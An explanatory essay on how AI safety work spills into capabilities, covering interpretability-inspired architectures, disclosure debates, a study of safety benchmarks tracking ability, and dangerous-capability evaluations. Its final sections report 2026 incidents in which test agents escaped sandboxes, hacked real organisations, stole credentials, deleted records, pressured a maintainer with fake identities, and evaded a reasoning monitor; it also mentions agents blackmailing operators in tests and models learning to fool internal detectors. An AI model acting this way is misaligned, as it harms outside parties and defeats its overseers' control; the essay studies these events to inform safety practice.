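Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, which closed most of the gap between the two earlier SSMs, at 24.9 and 24.0, and a Transformer, at 20.6.

A hybrid model with two attention layers and H3 layers everywhere else scored 19.6 (lower is better), beating the Transformer. The same hybrid built with Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction-head test, scored 19.8, so a model that kept two attention layers could do nearly as well without H3. Without attention layers, H3 was 3 points better than Gated State Spaces. The gap shrank to 0.2 in the hybrids, presumably because the attention layers could handle the recall that Gated State Spaces did poorly.

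The attention layers also mattered in other tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 125-million-parameter hybrid averaged 53.9% without worked examples. GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size, averaged 50.8%, and H3 without attention averaged 40.4%. Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, and it still had slightly lower perplexity than GPT-Neo (5.4 against 5.7). The SSM's running summary let a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generate text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer, and a separate technique called FlashConv made training faster.

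Interpretability may have contributed more through the tests than through the layer. Fu and colleagues ran the tests on tiny models with 5,000 training examples, whereas each comparison on web text required training on 50 billion tokens. A test that can rule out a bad architecture with so little compute is useful to anyone designing a new one.

### From Hyena to models in use

An overlapping group of researchers generalised H3 into Hyena. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) describes its tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At a fixed text length, models ranked in the same order on these tests as on a large body of real text, which suggests that the tests measured something useful. With 355 million parameters, Hyena came within 0.1 of a GPT-style model's perplexity using about 18% less computation, which the paper rounds to 20%. It was faster than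 a well-optimised version of attention only on texts longer than about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes an acknowledgement from the Hyena paper that the work "would not have been possible without" several influences, including research on how Transformers work internally. The April 2023 version of the paper has no such line in its acknowledgements. The quoted line is evidence of influence, but authors are generous in acknowledgements, and it can't show how long Hyena would have taken without that research.

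Mamba is the best-known descendant of this line. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined the H3 design with another standard part of the Transformer and let the SSM's settings depend on the token it was reading, so the model could keep relevant information and ignore the rest. They motivated the change with two toy tasks, one of them named after induction heads. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as a comparable Transformer. Mamba still has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, so it cannot exactly copy a long enough passage.

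Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, so they don't show three groups turning to interpretability independently. But other researchers have since used the same ideas. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) treats associative recall as a main weakness of architectures built from gates and convolutions. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) modifies attention so that induction heads can form in a model with fewer and narrower layers. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) still uses associative recall tests to compare architectures.

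The mechanism seems to have had less lasting influence than the tests. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that attention solves associative recall by induction, while Mamba retrieves the answer directly. Mamba did need a short convolution, which mixes each token with its near neighbours, and H3's shift SSM is a convolution of this kind. So Mamba still relied on a part that H3 used to imitate an induction head, but mostly for a different purpose.

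AI21, NVIDIA and IBM have released language models that add some attention to Mamba layers, as the H3 hybrids added it to H3 layers. But *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) still called Transformers the dominant architecture for language in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot rule out that those models use some of this work. On the public evidence, the H3 line made some commercial models cheaper to run but did not produce the most capable ones.

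A stronger candidate for a lasting gain came from researchers working on speed. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Keeping these "attention sinks" in memory let a model process very long streams of text without breaking down. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a learned component with a similar purpose. This discovery about what happens inside a model has lasted, but it did not require safety research. That suggests a fairly high r_h for interpretability too, since engineers have their own reasons to look inside their models.

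### Whether to publish

Concern about H3 among some safety researchers helped start a public argument in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability research. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. He wanted the field to grow and thought secrecy would hinder that. But he expected successful interpretability research to produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and he thought researchers would have to work privately by then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought people who favour secrecy should first address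 the open publication of capabilities research, which he considered a much bigger problem.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, argued that researchers should decide case by case whether to publish a result, based on how much it would help alignment compared with capabilities. They suggested showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that publishing several minor results without harm is little evidence that publishing a major one would be safe, because a few decisions are likely to account for most of the impact.

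In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan played down H3 itself. He wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of these had led to real gains in capabilities, let alone gains that persisted as models grew. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail in this way. Someone asked for exceptions besides attention, and a reply listed three, including residual connections, which let information skip layers.

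Another commenter replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. This commenter could name only one new alignment method, activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others suggested a few more, such as methods for editing a model's stored facts. The same commenter thought general discoveries would usually benefit capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities are easier to advance and more people work on them, and so recommended studying models' values specifically. However, a narrow project is less likely to uncover a problem nobody has thought of.

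Capabilities don't necessarily gain more from interpretability just because they are easier to improve. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that one more way to do something may add little if many already exist, while the first workable way to do something hard could be extremely valuable. In terms of replaceability, r_h would be high and r_b low, and interpretability could reduce risk even if most of its applications were in capabilities, provided that researchers actually find a workable alignment method.

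In March 2024, after reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest case that interpretability had concrete effects on capabilities. He said the earlier argument that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models now seemed substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability little of the credit, because researchers had long studied how models handle toy tasks.

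The record so far may also be a poor guide to the future. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that interpretability might have produced few capability gains simply because it was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. A commenter on Soares's post relayed a related point from a conversation with Habryka and others, that trial and error becomes more expensive as models do, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas. The H3 tests, which replaced long training runs with tiny experiments, fit that prediction. Work on induction heads by Muşat and colleagues could be useful in the same way. They found that, in a simplified Transformer, the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the text length. They meant to explain how the mechanism forms, but an engineer might take the result as a reason to begin training on shorter texts.

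Some researchers thought secrecy would do more harm than good. Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction-heads paper, wanted a large, open field that judged research by what it revealed about models rather than whether it improved them. He thought that research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improve because thousands of people use them and complain. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models. Someone who expects interpretability to advance through a single great insight has less reason to accept that trade, since a small group could find the insight in private.

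### Interpretability as a training method

The argument about alignment benefits has also changed since 2023, as researchers have begun to use interpretability during training. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts and blocked those patterns during training. This cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task.

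In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire used signals from inside a model as a reward in reinforcement learning. The signals helped detect claims the model had probably made up, and training with this reward reduced such claims by more than half in a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

These results weaken the claim that interpretability has done nothing for alignment, though both come from models far smaller than the leading ones. They also create a more direct route to capability spillover than H3 did. Companies want models that make fewer things up, so a method like Goodfire's improves the product much as RLHF does. If the method works at scale, the main hazard of interpretability will no longer be that capabilities researchers reuse its findings.

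Training on these signals also risks weakening the protection they provide. A model rewarded for looking honest to an internal detector may become more honest, or it may learn to represent falsehoods in a way the detector misses, which would make the model look more honest and the detector less useful.

### Secrecy in practice

Two AI safety groups have adopted general policies on disclosure rather than relying only on case-by-case judgement. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Its work was mostly theoretical, and one reason for the policy was that it feared helping people build more capable AI. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, published a policy that year which sorted projects into secret, private and public, with rules about who could know about each.

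The harm that such rules prevent is hard to measure, because it would come from results that outsiders have never seen. The drawbacks are a little easier to identify. A researcher who cannot publish gets less criticism and has less to show future employers, and donors have to take more on trust. MIRI said in December 2020 that the main research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The problems may have been too hard, and outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge whether criticism would have exposed the failure sooner.

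A secrecy rule also has to take effect before anyone knows how others will use a result. Physicists who withheld fission results before the Second World War had a particular weapon in mind. Olsson and colleagues were studying how a language model repeats a name, and their finding did not clearly suggest a new architecture. Even a group that followed Hobbhahn and Chan's advice might well have published it.

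## A 2024 study of whether safety scores track general ability

The disputes over RLHF and H3 depended on guesses about what other people would have done. Some researchers would rather settle part of the question by measurement. If safety work raises a safety score without changing general ability, then safety and capabilities can be separated, at least in that case.

*Safetywashing*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and other researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, is the main attempt to measure, across many safety tests, how often a better score just reflects a more capable model. The title is their word for passing off a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety.

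### One number for ability

The study covered 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Each model had scores on 12 capability tests, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single number per model can summarize most of the variation in the 12 scores.

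To get that number, the researchers standardised the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that varied most between models, and took each model's sum as its capabilities score. This one score captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. Finally, they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capabilities score and each safety test.

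The table below illustrates the method with invented numbers for five models and two capability tests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Higher numbers in the last three columns indicate a safer model.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Lack of hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.1 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
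| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 45 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 25 | −0.3 | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 35 | 0.8 | 55 | 80 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.1 | 70 | 50 | 45 |

When there are only two tests and their results are positively correlated, the tests get equal weight, so the capabilities score is the sum of the standardised results divided by √2. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.38 in maths, so it scores 1.09/1.41, or about 0.8.

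If d is the gap between a model's rank on ability and its rank on a safety test, and n is the number of models, then without ties:

**correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Someone who already knew the capabilities scores would learn little from this test. The correlation is −10% for jailbreak resistance and −90% for lack of hazardous knowledge.

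The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test at that level is about as closely correlated with them as they are with each other. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

### Which scores rose and which fell

These are the correlations for chat models. The middle column holds those within 40% of zero in either direction.

| Area | Rises with ability | Weak relation | Falls with ability |
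|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | | |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ Ambiguous −37.3% | |
| Calibration | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% | |
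| Robustness | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | GCG attack −28.4%, human-written jailbreaks −31.4% | TAP attack −42.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge | | | Biology −87.5%, cybersecurity −86.0%, chemistry −81.1% |

Scores on around half of the study's safety tests correlated closely with general ability. The alignment tests are among them because people like competent answers, and these tests measure which answers people like or an AI judge predicts they would like. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

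More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. But they were more likely to repeat back whatever answer the user seemed to favour, and they behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games used to measure harm and power-seeking. The researchers suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capabilities while tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without checking the numbers.

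Whether a safety score tracks general ability can depend on the formula used. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, where lower is better, also includes a term for uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Across models, the Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy. RMS calibration error leaves the uncertainty term out.

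Scores on older robustness tests tracked general ability more closely than scores on newer ones. AdvGLUE, an older test, adds typos and misleading rewordings to ordinary language questions. Scores on the ordinary questions already had a 61.7% correlation with general ability, and the changes did little to make AdvGLUE measure something separate. Scores on newer tests of jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's refusals, did not track general ability. Image models showed the same difference between older and newer tests. Safety scores for hazardous knowledge must fall as general ability rises, because a model that learns more biology also learns more dangerous biology.

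### What the correlations leave open

Greater ability probably raises the safety scores here, rather than safety work raising ability, so none of these figures measures capability spillover. For example, preference scores track ability closely across models, but training GPT-4 on human preferences (RLHF) barely changed its exam results.

The correlations are more informative about r_b, the share of the protection that others would soon have supplied anyway. Companies make models more capable for their own reasons. If truthfulness scores rise as a result, research that only raises those scores has a high r_b. A high r_b weakens the case for funding the research, but it isn't evidence that the research adds to the hazard.

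A low correlation with general ability does not show that a safety test is good, since grading models by coin toss would also produce a correlation close to zero. A property that improves with ability can still be very important, because it may improve too slowly, or the test may cover the easy cases and miss the rare failures people worry about. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarising the study, acknowledges that a high correlation may only mean that the test fails to capture the property.

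A commenter on that post raised the more basic problem that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training. Safety scores and capability may therefore correlate because both have risen over time. In the toy example, if model E's developer trains it to resist jailbreaks and its safety score rises from 50 to 90, the correlation jumps from −10% to 70%, though no model's general ability has changed. The commenter added that someone could deliberately lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

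One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal, that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests, and that they may not last, but defended them as a starting point and thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques. Restricting the comparison to such models may not be enough. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from inside Anthropic, reports that agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does things like blackmail its operators in a test, fell to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic had added training data aimed at that problem, but on a chart of its models the drop could easily look like a result of greater general ability.

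### Should safety researchers leave the rest to industry?

The researchers recommend that every new safety test be reported with its capabilities correlation, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that bigger models will not solve. Other properties "can be left to capabilities researchers". This is a form of differential technological development that uses the correlation as its measurement. They add that safety may get only a small share of computing power if AI starts to automate AI research, and that using this share on problems more capable models will solve anyway would waste it.

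The study does not treat every link between safety and ability as bad. In its ideal case, researchers would find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that each more capable model is also safer. They could then work on the remaining safety properties.

The rule may exclude the work that matters most for advanced systems. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise an AI whose work people cannot fully check, such as a program that may contain subtly malicious code. Its supporters think it will be unavoidable once AI surpasses human experts. *Safetywashing* treats scalable oversight as highly liable to misuse because scores on its two datasets, GPQA and QuALITY, track general ability.

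But GPQA offered its graduate-level science questions for experiments on whether human experts can get true answers from a system that knows more than they do. A stronger model's higher score on those questions doesn't show whether a method of supervision works. The researchers who ran the 2024 study accept a similar point about the Brier score, which they think may be fine for comparing techniques on a single model.

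The researchers reply that such norms rarely hold, because once a test is popular, people raise their scores by using a better model. BBQ Disambiguated gives the model enough information to answer each question. Its creators presented it as a contrast to the ambiguous version, but the researchers say Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

The study's argument seems right about the benchmarks but less convincing about the research area. A rule based on correlations applies only to problems that people already know how to test in existing models. The hardest problems with more advanced systems may be ones that nobody knows how to test yet and that don't occur in current models.

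### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Later evidence supports the idea of a single ability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that such a factor is largely a proxy for model size. The 2024 data fit that reading, since base models' capabilities scores had a 96.5% correlation with the computation used to train them.

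Several of the same researchers then built the kind of test they had asked for. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers asked a model a neutral question about a fact to establish what it "believed", then gave it a reason to lie, such as a request to write a misleading press statement, and checked whether it contradicted itself. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. So two things that people had grouped together as truthfulness moved in opposite directions with scale. The fall in honesty may be partly an artefact, because a model without a consistent belief cannot count as lying, which presumably raises the honesty scores of small models that know less.

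The closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 study is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), which collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for its main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The results held for models released both before and after October 2024. They fit the 2024 study fairly well except on bias, where the earlier study had found most of its main tests only weakly related to ability. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result reported when a commercial model is released, was more closely related to reasoning than to other bias tests.

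Tests of what models do when given tasks and tools are less consistent. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which pressures agents to hit a performance target, the larger of two gpt-oss models was unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one was safe. The larger of two Qwen3.6 models, by contrast, was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and did worse in only 1.2%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes that several report more misbehaviour, or more vulnerability to attack, in more capable models, though the review did not verify this.

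*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small sample can mislead. General knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks among 21 models, but −0.16 among 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished among 18. The 2024 study calls for similar caution. Even if its 26 chat models were independent of one another, which they were not, a measured correlation of 30% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −10% to 60%.

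The most recent models show a similar pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on situations involving human rights. GPT-6.1 Sol led by 0.54 points on the benchmark's own measure of capability, but it was only slightly better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on avoiding harm.

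It's also doubtful that a single score can capture safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models on eight safety tests, while three explained 77%. One of the three was refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so a jailbreak test can reward a model for being unhelpful even if its scores are independent of ability. However, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found a general alignment factor across 24 models, with self-preservation as an exception, so whether safety has a single score depends on the tests used. The Center for AI Safety now ranks models on risk separately from its text and vision leaderboards, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, but its Risk Index is an average of six different tests.

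A more direct way to separate safety from capabilities is to change one model and measure both before and after. In August 2026 Anthropic described using AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score while preserving capability. For deception in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they closed an average of 85% of the gap. Anthropic reports that its best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

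Experiments like this avoid most of the problems with comparing different models, but they measure only one kind of spillover, because a capability test does not record how many people want to use the result.

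## Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a virus. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Of all AI safety work, these tests most resemble gain-of-function research, because testers try to bring out the harmful ability, much as the flu researchers tried to make their virus spread. RLHF and interpretability, by contrast, added to capabilities as a side effect.

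People in AI safety noticed early that testing models for dangerous abilities resembles gain-of-function research. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* considers a case where researchers know which abilities a model would need to take power from people, and want an alarm that goes off when a model starts to acquire them. To test the alarm, they would need a model with some of those abilities, so they would have to build part of what they feared. If they weren't allowed to build it, they would have to get the alarm right without experiments.

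One reply pointed out that biologists use the term "gain of function" for a few specific properties, such as how easily a pathogen spreads, so bacteria altered to make insulin don't count. The commenter argued that AI researchers should likewise say which functions they consider dangerous, and suggested including the ability to find software flaws that nobody else knows about. By 2026 AI companies were routinely testing their models for that ability.

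### How an evaluation works

A high score on a difficult task doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the things someone needs to cause a particular harm to the rungs of a ladder. They already have some of them, such as money, training or equipment, and a model may supply others. Help that is enough for a state weapons programme can still leave a novice far short. For example, a model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't provide the centrifuges. A good evaluation therefore specifies the harm and who is attempting it, and estimates how much further the model would take them than the tools they already have.

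Testers usually measure something easier that stands in for the harm. In biology, they may ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. For hacking, they often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they hide secret text on a computer and tell an AI agent to break in and retrieve it. The agent is a model that can run commands and use other software, and it may work alone for hours. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep it from affecting real systems.

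Testers try to bring out a model's full ability, which refusals and filters can hide. An attacker may get around these safeguards, so a test that stops at the first refusal can make a capable model look harmless. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI. The company's gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version that OpenAI had tuned to be as capable as possible scored higher than human experts.

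Some testers only switch off a filter, which exposes what the model can already do. Others train the model further, which can give it new abilities. This further training is closer to what virologists mean by gain of function.

### A deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss

Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and train it further. OpenAI can't recall it if someone finds a harmful use. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous risk assessment for such a release should therefore cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

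Before the release, Wallace and colleagues made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that were as capable in biology and in hacking as they could make them. They compared these with three open-weight models from other developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its name for the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

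The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model. The hacking version did no better than o3. In the simulated networks that most resembled a real target, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached the High capability level, and the company released gpt-oss.

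The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not tune the rival open models the way they tuned gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. They also had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

The study itself seems to have added little hazard. OpenAI kept the tuned versions private and described its methods only in general terms, and other people had already published open models with the refusals removed. The model's release matters more, and the study helped justify it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important. In such a series, each developer can claim a high r_h because a nearly equivalent model is already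 available.

### Can a chatbot teach a novice to make a virus?

Testing a model alone can't show how much it would help a person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type not known to cause disease, with a gene that makes cells glow green.

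Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the procedures before failing. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

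So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers caution against treating the result as a worst case.

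CSIS describes another study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. In the wet-lab trial, models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a novice may not notice.

The trial measured a hazard while adding very little to it. It used existing models, and nobody made a dangerous virus. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing before authorising it. The board was not fully independent, because two of its members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, as testers often do when they test hacking ability, but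 a person still had to carry out every step.

### The gain-of-function objection

Some safety researchers deliberately build small examples of AI failure. They might train a model that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer, then look for ways to detect the change in advance. Christiano defended this kind of experiment in comments on his 2023 post about RLHF.

A critic there wrote that it rested on the same arguments people use to justify gain-of-function research. The critic did not consider this decisive, but expected similar failures and thought too few people were pessimistic enough about their own plans. The critic also doubted the benefit. If weak and strong systems turn on their overseers for the same reasons, weak ones will do it first without any help, and researchers will have time to respond. If the reasons differ, a demonstration in a weak system may convince nobody,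 or lead people to work on the wrong problem.

Christiano answered that many of these experiments involve nothing that could leak. A weak model that overpowers a weak overseer doesn't make a takeover by a stronger model more likely. He also disagreed that such failures would necessarily appear early without help, and said researchers can provoke them by giving a weak model a weak overseer. He expected most machine-learning researchers to find it very persuasive if a model turned on its overseer after a long record of good behaviour, and thought the example would help them develop ways to detect and correct the problem.

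He treated riskier work separately. His example was training a model on tasks similar to a dangerous one to see how close the model was to having the dangerous ability, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss two years later. He thought the decision to do such work, as with virus research, should depend on its risks and benefits, and that it would be quite bad to have potentially catastrophic systems and never test them. But he expected researchers to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people choose to do it, so he thought outside oversight was reasonable.

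### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, much stronger models than the ones Christiano had in mind attacked real organisations during tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were taking an internal hacking test when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

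Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was working out what it could do, and doing so fairly cautiously.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests, and two days later it stopped all its hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. One model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic later added that this model had deleted records. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. A third broke into another company's web application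 but stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

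Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one left behind.

Anthropic had restarted its hacking tests by 31 August, when it published Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). All three organisations tightened their procedures:

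| Organisation | What it paused | What it changed or began to change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned training run, still on hold on 26 August | Stronger isolation; monitoring of written reasoning when its stronger models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning; for the most severe alerts, a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
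| Anthropic | Hacking tests; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | A live monitor that blocks escape attempts; outside testers asked to verify isolation, check that tasks are solvable and tell the model what is off limits |
| AISI | All runs of the evaluation, within an hour of the alert; internal access to the most capable models | Internet access only with a specific justification; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable as intended |

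### Harm from the test and harm in ordinary use

These tests differed greatly from ordinary use. The testers told the agents to attack something and removed the filters that would normally stop them. Anthropic also told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools.

Some of the tasks were also close to impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. At AISI, faulty instructions sometimes suggested to the agent that it could not finish without going beyond the intended task.

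The usual safeguards would probably have prevented much of the damage. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running its model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But both companies were checking their own products and already knew what to look for.

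Another of Anthropic's safeguards, an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, would have failed. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The tests can't account for everything, though. In May, during training, OpenAI's agents had already begun to reach the internet and exchange messages without permission. In some of AISI's runs, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic also gave its models simulated programming jobs that had nothing to do with hacking, and Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in about 60% of runs. The jobs were impossible to finish any other way, so that figure is weak evidence about everyday work,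 but it does suggest that a model can overstep without being told to attack.

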